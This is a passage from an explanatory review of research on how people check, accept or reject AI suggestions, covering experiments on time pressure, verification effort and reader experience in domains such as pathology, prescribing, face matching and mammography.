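Accuracy can even rise if the person is a little too suspicious. If the AI is wrong in only 45 of the 100 doubtful cases, dropping those objections produces a net gain of ten right decisions. Beck's participants may have been too suspicious in this way, because they rejected quite a few correct readings.

Another possible explanation is that people who have to type the right value must first look it up, and may find that the AI's figure was correct. The requirement would then prevent overcorrections partly by making people check again, and not only because they avoid the extra work. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but the increase in accepted mistakes is easier to explain by people avoiding work, because a second check should also help them confirm that a wrong figure is wrong.

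Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Accuracy weights them equally. But a wrong emissions figure that a reviewer has approved looks verified to everyone who uses it later, whereas a needless objection may only make somebody recheck the table. An employer who is more worried about accepted mistakes could follow Beck and colleagues' suggestion and split the job, so that one group judges the readings and another corrects those the first group rejects. The judges would then have no reason to avoid saying "incorrect". They would presumably also send more correct readings to be redone, and the employer would have to pay for the extra work.

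### Mistakes that more effort doesn't reveal

How often participants caught a mistake depended heavily on what kind of mistake it was.

| What was wrong with the AI's reading | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Altered digits, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Right kind of value, but from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Value that broke the reporting rules | 31% |

Participants could catch an altered digit by comparing two numbers, and a value from the wrong cell by finding the right row and column. Both checks took some effort but no particular knowledge. A summary of the reporting rules was at the bottom of every screen, yet more than two thirds of participants missed the mistakes that depended on them. They could look up a rule in seconds but had trouble recognising that it applied to the table above.

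The same problem can also lead people to reject correct answers. The AI read a table from the company BlackBerry correctly, but to recognize this, participants had to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways, using either the average for the local grid or the power contracts they have bought. Only 21% of participants judged the reading to be correct, and the rest rejected it.

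In the three-step model, these people did check, but *d*, the chance that a check reveals the mistake, was low. Making corrections easier wouldn't have helped them, and making the rules easier to look up might not have either. For someone who lacks the concept, the effort of checking includes learning it. I would not rely heavily on the exact percentages, because the experiment used only ten tables, and a single confusing one could account for most of the gap.

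The time participants took is consistent with this. They spent about as long on wrong readings as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds on average), and about as long on incorrect verdicts as on correct ones. In the regression, participants who took longer over the whole task accepted fewer wrong readings but also rejected more right ones.

The bonus made no detectable difference either. The task may have been too difficult, since a bonus can't give participants knowledge they lack. The bonus was also small. It paid £0.75 to the top tenth of participants, on top of £1.95 for the task, so it was worth about 7.5p to someone with an average chance of winning. In the maze experiments, where a bonus did reduce overreliance, each correct answer earned up to 50 cents. Beck and colleagues mention both possible explanations, and the result is weak evidence against incentives in general.

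Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 of the participants had filled in a short questionnaire on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view accepted fewer wrong readings, overcorrected more, and were more accurate overall. Starting with three right or three wrong readings had no clear effect on later verdicts. People may have judged each table afresh, or many may never have noticed the early mistakes.

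The sceptics were more accurate partly because four of the seven readings were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to object. Rejecting ten percentage points more of all readings, right or wrong, would have raised accuracy by about 1.4 points. If the AI erred only one time in ten, doing so would lower accuracy by eight points. Sceptics may also have been better at spotting mistakes, but their higher accuracy here doesn't establish that.

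Some of the people who accepted a value that broke the rules would probably have picked it by themselves, but the experiment can't show how many because it had no group that read the tables without an AI.

### Who checks a chatbot's answer

People usually have to leave a chatbot conversation to check what the chatbot told them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded how often they do. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer that included working links to sources. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could click a button to open Google's results for the question, and they were free to use anything else. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

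Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI page for every one of the six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 checked some answers and not others. People were not detectably more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Yet when the researchers asked participants how they had decided what to trust, 115 described checking under certain conditions.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to verify depends mainly on the person. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside pages. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so what participants found while checking may have affected their trust. Participants were more likely to open outside pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

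This is only weak evidence against the cost-benefit account. Under the checking rule, a person who sees all six questions as equally risky should check either all of them or none, so two people with slightly different views of the chatbot can end up at opposite extremes. The logs fit this explanation about as well as they fit a fixed habit. Telling the two apart would require changing how much effort a check takes and seeing who switches.

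These people were probably keener to check than most people, because many others abandoned the survey rather than install the extension, and the researchers excluded anyone who copied every answer from the chatbot and finished in under five minutes.

Surveys give higher figures. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) asked 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria how they verify AI answers, and 84.6% said they cross-check them against other sources. The typical respondent named a single source, most often Google. The question didn't capture how often they do this, so someone who looks up one answer in fifty counts as a verifier. The respondents were also mostly young, well educated and recruited through social media.

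The survey contains a hint that people check less when checking takes more effort. A bad connection makes every check slower and harder, and 80.7% of people who complained of slow loading or weak internet signals said they cross-check, compared with 87.2% of the others. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. There was a clearer difference among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources. Of these, 91.5% said they cross-check, compared with 80.8% of the rest, as one would expect if people check more when they think the AI errs more often.

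Much less is known about chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's service assistant or a hospital's advice tool. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) finds few direct studies of such systems in real use. Its table lists 18 studies, mostly from related settings such as AI-assisted search. All 18 examine whether people relied on the AI, but only six examine whether people checked its answers, and two examine whether people were sceptical of them. Researchers therefore often see that people relied on the AI less and infer that they checked it more.

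People may have less reason to check what an organisation's own chatbot tells them, because the chatbot seems to have the organisation's approval. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal didn't let the airline make the passenger responsible for checking.

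### Opening the source and still missing the mistake

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish trying to verify from succeeding, which corresponds to the difference between *k* and *d*. The distinction matters for the chatbot experiment because people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong.

The choice of questions helps explain this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For the question about plant species, the right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot said Venezuela, which a Wikipedia list also ranked higher. A person could check carefully and become more convinced of the mistake. The result shows that searching can fail on questions like these, but gives little evidence about questions that a quick search settles.

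Participants who made more use of other AI tools gave more right answers. But a given person did no better on the questions where they used such tools more than usual, so the difference may be due to the kind of person who uses them. People also agreed more often with wrong answers from a chatbot with a friendly tone, which used emojis and enthusiastic phrases, though the tone had no detectable effect on whether they checked.

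An older experiment is a clearer test because the source its participants could check was reliable and contained the answer. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses logs from the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs for invented patients. One drug on each list was dangerous for the patient. The software either warned about it, missed it and raised a false alarm about a safe drug, or gave no warnings. The students could check a drug reference built into the program, and the researchers had told them that the warnings could be wrong and that the reference took priority.

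Fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it than when they had no software support. With correct warnings, they opened it about as often as without support. Students seem to have used the warnings to decide what to check, much as people used the boxes in the chocolate experiments.

Students who didn't open the relevant reference made more errors, but many who opened it still made them. Among those who opened the reference for the safe drug, 45.9% followed the false alarm and left the drug out. Similarly, 46% of students with the faulty software and 35% of students with no software prescribed the dangerous drug despite having opened the page that would have revealed the problem. The logs record only that a page was open, so some students may have skimmed past the warning, and others may have read it without seeing that it applied to their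 patient.

Students who did not follow the false alarm spent somewhat more of their time in the references (29.7%) than those who did (23.6%). The students chose how long to read, so the more careful or knowledgeable ones may have both read more and been less likely to follow the false alarm. The evidence for the software's effect on reading time is stronger, because every student worked both with and without it. They spent 34% of their time in the references without support, 26.6% with faulty warnings and 18.2% with correct ones.

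| Study | How it measured checking | Checked every time | Never checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Log of non-AI web pages, six questions | 41% | 32% |
| *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* | Log of drug references, six patients | 28% | 9% |
| Oyemike and colleagues | Survey answers | Not measured | 15% |

The medical students had a reference one click away and were told to treat the patients as real, which may be why so many of them checked at least once. The percentages also measure different things, since a student counts as having checked a patient after opening any one drug page, even if it wasn't the relevant one.

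Links in a chatbot's answer are also supposed to put the right page one click away. A 2025 experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, found that people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources. Explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources may help by making checking easier, but they may also sometimes change what people believe without anyone opening them. In the chatbot experiment, only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened came from links the chatbot supplied. Most people evidently preferred to search for themselves, perhaps because the search button was right there, or because they didn't want the chatbot to choose the evidence.

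People don't always correct what they doubt, either. Liu and colleagues (2026), also in the review, logged 77 people as they worked with a language model on quizzes, summaries and travel plans. The researchers had planted false information in the model's answers. Those who relied on the model most tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading of the task, and some hesitated over the false information but accepted it anyway. One would expect people to accept errors they doubt when correcting them takes a lot of work, though the review doesn't report how much work it would have taken here.

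General warnings do little to help. In a randomised trial with medical students, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they responded to its diagnostic advice, just as the word "Verify" hadn't helped Skitka's students in the 1990s. Describing where a particular AI tends to fail worked better in a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, where people detected more errors across three kinds of task. People can use such a description to decide which outputs to check and what to look for, so it can both save effort and raise *d*.

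### Harder checks and longer lists

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that automation bias can occur even when people do a single task, typically when they are diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and when the automation's output is complex to verify. Researchers in aviation and process control had long thought that the bias arose only when people did several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera reviewed studies published between 1983 and 2015, keeping 40 of 890 papers, six of them from health care, and rated how complex verification was in each task. They suggested that the mental load of the decision was responsible for the bias.

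The evidence for this was weak. Studies reported the bias in very different ways, and few tested whether errors made with automation differed significantly from those of a group without it. Tasks that are complex to verify also differ from simpler ones in many other ways, so comparing studies can't show that the complexity caused the bias.

The prescribing experiment tested this more directly. The simple cases listed three drugs, and the complex ones listed eight, with more symptoms, test results and allergies to compare them with. Contrary to expectations, Lyell and colleagues found that complexity had no effect on automation bias. Based on the logs, students appear to have spent less time checking each drug in the complex cases. When they used the references, they spent about a third of their time in them for short lists and a fifth for long ones. Given the typical time per case, that is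 very roughly 18 seconds of reading per drug on the short lists and 8 on the long ones. Yet they were about as likely to open the reference that mattered in complex cases as in simple ones.

The complex cases, however, mainly required more checks rather than harder ones, because each drug still had its own page with a clear answer. The emissions tables made individual checks harder, and the share of mistakes caught fell from 82% to 31%. But no group worked without the AI, so it is unclear how much of that drop was due to the AI. A direct test would keep the number of outputs constant, vary how hard each one is to verify, and include people who do the same work without an AI.

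A separate analysis of the prescribing experiment also weakened the explanation based on mental load. Students who missed the dangerous drug had, on the whole, experienced less load than those who caught it, possibly because they had done less work. Load may still discourage people from starting a check.

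## What deadlines do to the acceptance of wrong suggestions

A deadline can make people check less often and more hastily. It can also affect someone who checks everything, through anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to be drawn toward the first figure they see. The usual explanation is that people start from that figure and adjust it until the answer seems reasonable. Adjusting takes effort, so a hurried person stops sooner and ends up closer to the AI's answer.

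But considering advice takes time too. Suppose someone needs 20 seconds to form a judgment and another 10 to read the AI's answer and compare the two. With 30 seconds, they do both. With only 20, the result depends on when the AI's answer appears. If it appears only after they have given their own answer, they keep their own and barely look at the advice. If it is on the screen from the start, they can accept it in two seconds. The same deadline can therefore lower reliance on the AI in one setting and raise it in another.

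Hurried people make more mistakes even without an AI, so an experiment can show that a deadline makes a wrong suggestion more damaging only if it compares hurried and unhurried people both with and without the suggestion. Few experiments make this comparison.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

In a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and later with AI. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The images were split into two sets of ten, matched for difficulty, and each participant started with a randomly chosen set and time condition. Ten seconds is short but not unreasonable, because counting cells takes too long and pathologists normally estimate this percentage by eye.

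The AI was a real cell-detection program trained on breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest, many of which came from other collections. Along with its estimate, it marked the cells it had detected and showed example images as an explanation.

| Measure | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the true percentage, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
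| Average distance from the true percentage, with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average distance from the true percentage in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Relative reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Hurried work with the AI was closer to the truth than unhurried work without it (12.2 points off versus 13.6). A laboratory with a backlog might care more about this than about anything else in the table. However, the round with the AI always came second, so practice may have contributed, and Rosbach and colleagues don't test the difference between these two figures. Across both time conditions, the improvement with the AI was statistically clear.

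It is less clear that the countdown reduced accuracy. Over the whole experiment, its effect could have been chance (p = 0.19). For unaided work alone, a one-sided test for a decline gave p = 0.045, and an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.09. Accuracy dropped less with the AI, but the experiment does not establish that the AI reduced the countdown's effect.

Average errors were smaller, but of the 67 times the pathologists crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they gave up a correct answer in 38 and corrected a mistake in 29.

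The experiment is too small to rule out an effect of time pressure on how often people give up a correct answer for a wrong one, even though both counts were 19. If we treat the 560 AI-aided estimates as independent, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the countdown could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% or lowered it to 3%.

Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, because the estimates in the hurried cases were 8.4 points further from the truth. But this comparison has 19 cases on each side, and the cases vary a lot. Based on the reported standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to 21 points, which includes zero. The uncertainty is probably larger still, because the same pathologist or image can appear more than once among the 19.

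They attribute the greater severity to higher reliance, but the average rise in reliance is too small to explain it. If the AI's figure is 50 points from a pathologist's first estimate, a rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 moves the final estimate three points closer to the AI's figure. At the maximum distance of 100 points, the same rise moves it only six points. For their explanation to hold, reliance would have had to rise much more in these cases than it did on average.

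### When ordinary variation looks like reliance

The rise in reliance itself was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but it depends on how the researchers measured reliance. The weight of advice can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so they used a version that stays between the two:

relative reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI completely. They estimate 30% in the first round, the AI's figure is 50%, and two weeks later they estimate 20%. They have moved away from the AI's figure, so the weight of advice is −0.5. But their relative reliance is 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, the same as if they had moved a quarter of the way towards it.

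Ordinary variation between a person's two estimates for the same image therefore counts as AI influence. If the two estimates typically differ by as much as the second differs from the AI's figure, the person scores about 0.5 without having used the AI. Time pressure probably makes this worse, because the same images were hurried in both rounds and quick estimates tend to vary more. Relative reliance could then rise under the countdown even if nobody gave the AI more weight.

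Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that keeps the direction of movement, predicting the final estimate from the person's first estimate and the AI's figure. Without the countdown, the first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's figure 0.41. With it, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. This analysis is better, but it has a related problem. The AI's figure contains information about the image that a rough first estimate lacks, so it would help predict a person's second estimate even if they never saw the figure. It would help more when the first estimate was rougher.

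The evidence that the AI influenced these pathologists is much stronger than the evidence that the countdown increased its influence. Even when the AI's figure was further from the truth than the pathologist's own first estimate, it had a weight of 0.30 in the final answer, which would be hard to explain if the pathologists had ignored it. To find out what the countdown added, the researchers would have needed a second round without the AI, to show how much pathologists change their estimates anyway, with and without time pressure.

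*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), the team's earlier paper on how the AI confirmed some of the pathologists' own mistakes, gives nearly the same reliance figures (0.49 and 0.55), but it draws on the same estimates, so it is not a replication. It also reports that the pathologists felt almost equally confident with and without the countdown (3.63 and 3.65 on a five-point scale). If hurried experts don't feel less sure, they have no particular reason to return to a case later.

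### Timers that nobody had to obey

The largest rise in accepted mistakes comes from an experiment with logic puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to act as doctors for sick aliens. For each alien, participants used a list of symptoms and a set of if-then rules to choose one of several medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

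The main experiment had 316 participants, each with 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible. Half saw two timers. One counted down the 20 minutes. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien, turning orange and then red as the time ran out. Nothing happened when it reached zero, and people could carry on with the puzzle.

Among participants who saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, overreliance rose from 41% without timers to 59% with them. Among those who gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's, overreliance rose from 36% to 44%, which could be chance.

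The experiment gives only weak evidence that asking people for their own answer first protects them against time pressure. Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points among people who saw the AI's answer first and by 8 points among those who saw it second, but judging by the reported standard errors, that 10-point gap could be chance. With the timers on, people who saw the AI's answer first did overrely more than those who saw it second (p = 0.04).

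"Overreliance" here also includes accepting a medicine that was correct but not the best. A participant who verified that the AI's medicine worked and moved on without looking for a better one counts as overreliant. Under time pressure this is a sensible way to save effort, unlike accepting a wrong medicine unchecked. The scores suggest that many of the extra acceptances did limited damage. An 18-point rise in overreliance on the 40% of puzzles where the AI's answer was not the best means about seven more such acceptances per 100 puzzles. If each had lost a full point, the average score would have fallen by seven points, but it fell by three, from 77% to 74%. The drop was also smaller because some of these people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, and because relying on the AI more helped where it was right.

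The timers changed speed far more than accuracy. People who saw the AI's answer first took 76 seconds per puzzle without timers and 41 seconds with them, which works out to roughly 16 and 29 puzzles in a 20-minute session. Based on these averages, a participant without timers would accept about three of the AI's inferior or wrong answers per session and score about 12 points, while one with timers would accept about seven and score about 21. Whether the higher score is better depends on whether the seven mistakes would affect someone who later relies on the answers.

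Both groups had the same 20 minutes, the same instructions, and the same chance of a $3 bonus for the best performer, so the timers didn't make time any scarcer. If people had only weighed the benefit of checking against the time it took, the timers should have changed nothing. Perhaps the timers reminded people of a limit that the others had forgotten, or people read "recommended time" as an instruction. Either way, a manager who puts a clock on the screen may change how people check, even if the deadline stays the same.

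The effect may also outlast the pressure. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers on in every other block. Overreliance among those who saw the AI's answer first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a clear difference. But people who had been through a timed block kept up much the same pace after the timers disappeared. If hurried habits carry over like this, experiments that put the same person through both conditions in turn, as the pathologists' did, will tend to underestimate the effect of time pressure.

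### Less time to look at the evidence

In some jobs people see the evidence only briefly but can take their time over the AI's answer. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment on this situation, in which 129 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, and gave a final answer, with no time limit on either answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

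People normally take five or six seconds over such a pair, so only the two-second limit hurried them. They switched their answers in 17.7% of pairs under that limit, compared with 14.8% when they had ten seconds.

Hurried people had more mistakes to correct, which may explain why they switched to the system's answer more often. The reported averages imply that about 37% of first answers were wrong after two seconds and 32% after ten. Dividing the switching rates by these figures gives 48% and 46%. This is rough, because some switches went from right to wrong, but it suggests that people were about equally willing to defer to the system in both cases, and that hurried people disagreed with it more often. Hua and colleagues also note that hurried people had more opportunities to switch, but they don't calculate the effect.

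The system's wrong verdicts lowered accuracy at every viewing time. The drop was not clearly larger under time pressure, but each person saw only two wrong verdicts per condition. Relative to the first answers, accuracy on these pairs fell by 44% after two seconds and by 31% after ten. That is a substantial difference in the share of right answers lost, but the number lost can be almost the same. For example, if 40 of 100 first answers were right in the hurried condition and 50 in the unhurried one (invented numbers), people would lose about 18 right answers when hurried and 16 when not.

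The same issue affects the pathologists' counts of 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it. A negative consultation requires a correct first judgment, so if the countdown reduced the number of correct first judgments, equal counts would mean a higher rate of reversal per opportunity. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how many correct first judgments were followed by a wrong suggestion in each condition, and how many of those were reversed.

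In the face experiment, once the photographs had disappeared, participants could only compare the system's answer with their memory. Whether they switched to that answer depended on how confident they had been in their own, and hardly at all on whether the system was right. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched in 30% of cases where the system was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had been definite, they switched in 6.7% of cases either way.

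Even so, they would have done better to accept the system's answers more often. Their final answers were right about 79% of the time, while the system was right 92.3% of the time. An earlier version of the study, with an easier set of faces, produced the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues suspect that people were already too good at the easier task for the system to help much.

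### Searching less of the picture

Other experiments show more directly what hurried people leave out. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Most of each image was hidden, and the novices moved a small window across it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much they had inspected. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. For half of the bags, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time announced beforehand whether it had found a threat.

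People with 5 seconds moved the window faster but still covered less of the weapon-free bags before declaring them safe. They gave the right answer about 84% of the time, compared with 90% for those with more time. Most of the difference came from missed weapons, but late responses counted as "no threat", so some of these misses may have come from people running out of time. Hurried people did worse when the weapon was outside the quarter of the image where weapons usually appeared, while people with 10 seconds did equally well in both places. A reviewer who knows where an AI usually goes wrong could save time in the same way but miss the unusual mistakes.

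With the aid, people also searched less of a bag before declaring it safe. Time pressure didn't clearly reduce this searching further, and it didn't make people depend more on the aid. The experiment provided little evidence about the most dangerous case, in which the aid wrongly clears a bag, because this happened only twice per participant, each time near the end of a block, while the aid raised 16 false alarms.

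Hua and colleagues describe another experiment, on medical images, that did find such a combination. People with an automated aid inspected the images less under greater time pressure, and a highly reliable aid offset the harm that time pressure otherwise did to their performance.

Time pressure can also make people turn to a machine more often. In a 2009 experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, participants matched missiles to missions under time requirements that tightened towards the end. They then used the automated planner more often, although their overall strategy did not change significantly. Studies that show everyone the AI's answer can't detect this effect. If a hurried worker gives the AI twice as many tasks and overrelies on it at the same rate, twice as many AI mistakes can reach the finished work.

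### Why the experiments disagree

Earlier research on automated aids found that time pressure can make people follow them more. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and matched or exceeded its performance.

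Rosbach and colleagues contrast this work with Rieger and Manzey (2020), *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, which they cite as a case of people relying less on an aid when time is short. But the main results of its two luggage experiments concern accuracy, and lower accuracy doesn't show that people followed the aid less. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray. When the aid's advice came before their own inspection, the shorter limit lowered accuracy with and without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit lowered accuracy only for people working without the aid. Time pressure didn't improve results in either experiment, although it had in Rice and Keller's study.

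*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) provides better evidence that time pressure can lower reliance. The study separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to reach a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of study time depended on the task. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary of the results, shortening the time for the final decision usually reduced reliance on the AI. This is consistent with people falling back on the answer they already have when they have too little time to consider the advice.

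Extra time had the opposite effect in a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's help. According to both Swaroop's and Rosbach's teams, people who had more time moved further from the AI's answer and closer to their own knowledge. Outside AI research, a 2022 study of consumers' price judgments found no significant effect of time pressure on anchoring.

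| Experiment | What the time limit affected | When the AI's answer appeared | What less time did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | The whole estimate | With the image | Higher measured reliance, same number of negative consultations |
| Swaroop and colleagues, AI first | Pace of the whole session | With the puzzle | Overreliance up from 41% to 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, AI second | Pace of the whole session | After a first answer | 36% to 44%, possibly chance |
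| Hua and colleagues | Viewing the evidence | After a first answer | More switching, no clear rise in accepted mistakes |
| Rieger and colleagues | The whole search | Before the image | No clear change in dependence on the aid |
| Cao and colleagues | The final decision | After a first answer | Less following of the AI |

Which answer people already have when time runs out explains much of the conflict in the findings. When the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, people who run out of time tend to stay with it, and overreliance rises. When people have already committed to their own answer and lack the time to reconsider, they keep it. When only their time to view the evidence is short, their own answer is weaker but they have enough time to weigh the AI's, so they switch more often.

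The 2021 luggage experiment doesn't fit this pattern, since the aid gave its advice first and time pressure still didn't increase dependence on it. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies put people under much greater pressure, which may have left them little choice but to follow the aid. They also note that their task was fairly easy and their aid only moderately reliable. Participants were right 88% of the time without it and 86% with it, so they had little reason to rely on it.

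How good the AI is compared with a hurried person may therefore matter as much as the order. Suppose someone is right 90% of the time with enough time and 70% of the time in a rush, and the AI is right 85% of the time. If they can't tell which of its answers are wrong, they do best by ignoring the AI when they have time and accepting all its answers when they don't. The deadline then sharply raises their overreliance rate, even though accepting everything in a rush raises their accuracy from 70% to 85%.

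The alien puzzles resemble this example. Participants working without the AI scored 66% when unhurried and 51% with the timers, while the AI alone scored 70%. Its advantage grew from 4 points to 19, and overreliance rose sharply. In the face experiment, the system was far better than people at every viewing time. Its advantage grew only from about 25 points to 30, and people's willingness to defer to it hardly changed.

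This account fits the results partly because it was devised after them, and a handful of experiments with different tasks can't separate the effect of answer order from that of relative accuracy. The group without an AI in the alien study was small, and in the team's first experiment the timers didn't lower unaided scores. A fairer test would use a single task, vary the order of the answers and the phase that the time limit shortens, and include enough wrong suggestions to measure how often people accept them.

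The form of the deadline may matter too. Rosbach and colleagues note that real pathologists face a pile of specimens, not a countdown on each one, so they can decide where to save time. Someone with ten AI outputs and ten minutes can spend a minute on each, or accept eight unchecked and spend five minutes on each of the two riskiest. A fixed limit on each item rules out the second approach. Among the experiments in the table, only the alien puzzles let people use time saved on one item for another, and they mostly used it to treat more aliens.

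## Why less experienced people accept more wrong suggestions

Extra time lets people check more, but a check only helps someone who can recognise a mistake. Suppose an AI tells a law firm that a client has six years to bring a claim, when the limit is three. An experienced lawyer remembers the three-year limit and rejects the answer. A trainee who has never handled such a claim has no figure in mind, so she doesn't notice the error. Another half-remembers three years but assumes he is confusing it with some other limit. A third opens the statute, reads the general rule and misses the exception that applies.

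All three trainees accept the mistake. Anna has no independent answer to compare with the AI's, Ben has too little confidence in his own, and Carla can't recognise the mistake even when she looks for it. In the three-step model, Anna and Ben have a low *k*, because they never check, and Carla has a low *d*. Encouraging trainees to trust themselves would help only Ben.

### When giving way is sensible

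Ben's doubts may be well founded. In an invented example, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. An expert working alone would get 90 right, and a novice would get 40. The AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, and any two wrong answers to the same question are different.

The expert and the AI disagree on 28 questions. The expert is right on 18 of these and the AI on 8, so the expert does better by keeping their own answer. The novice and the AI disagree on 68 questions, of which the AI gets 48 right and the novice only 8. Like a hurried person with a more accurate AI, a novice who can't check further does best by always accepting the AI's answer, which here doubles their score from 40 to 80.

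Arnold and colleagues' 1998 theory of technology dominance predicts something similar for decision aids in general. As Rosbach and colleagues summarise it, people with little experience of a task are more likely to rely too much on automation, and reliance falls as experience grows. They cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder, in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision support system contradicted it. Lee and Moray found in 1992 that people tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

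How competent people feel affects whether they accept advice, and that feeling can be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) defines experts as people who see themselves as competent, whether or not they have credentials. It summarizes earlier research as showing that novices follow even poor advice, while experts discount even superior advice. Someone who only feels expert might resist wrong suggestions as firmly as a real expert does, but would also resist correct ones.

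This suggests a way to tell low confidence from an inability to recognise mistakes. Low confidence should make people accept more of the AI's suggestions, right or wrong, while an inability to recognise mistakes should make them accept more of only the wrong ones.

### Radiologists with misleading suggestions

The best-known experiment on experience and AI mistakes comes from breast screening. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

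| Readers | Number of readers | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers chose the right category for between two and three of the 12 mammograms, and very experienced readers for between five and six. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggested category that was too high.

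The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). There were only five of them, but judging by the spread within each group, their lead over the inexperienced readers when the AI's suggestion was wrong is too large to be chance. The five-point gap between the inexperienced and middle groups could easily be chance. Many years of practice partly protected readers in this experiment, though fewer years may have helped very little.

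The results would fit plain deference. Imagine that readers adopt the AI's category without judging it in a share *s* of cases, and otherwise go by their own reading, which is right with probability *a*. Then:

accuracy with right suggestions = *s* + (1 − *s*) · *a*

accuracy with wrong suggestions = (1 − *s*) · *a*

The difference between the two is *s*. Inexperienced readers would have followed the suggestion blindly in about 60% of cases, and their own readings would have been right 49% of the time. For very experienced readers, the figures would have been about 37% and 72%. These estimates assume that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder to read than the others.

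An inability to recognise mistakes would explain the results just as well. Inexperienced readers may have examined every suggestion and found the wrong ones as convincing as the right ones. Nobody read the mammograms without an AI, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. *Augmentation or erosion* includes the experiment among its nine main studies, but classes the evidence on harm from reliance, including this experiment, as coming from single studies or studies with limited designs.

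### Relying as much, but more selectively

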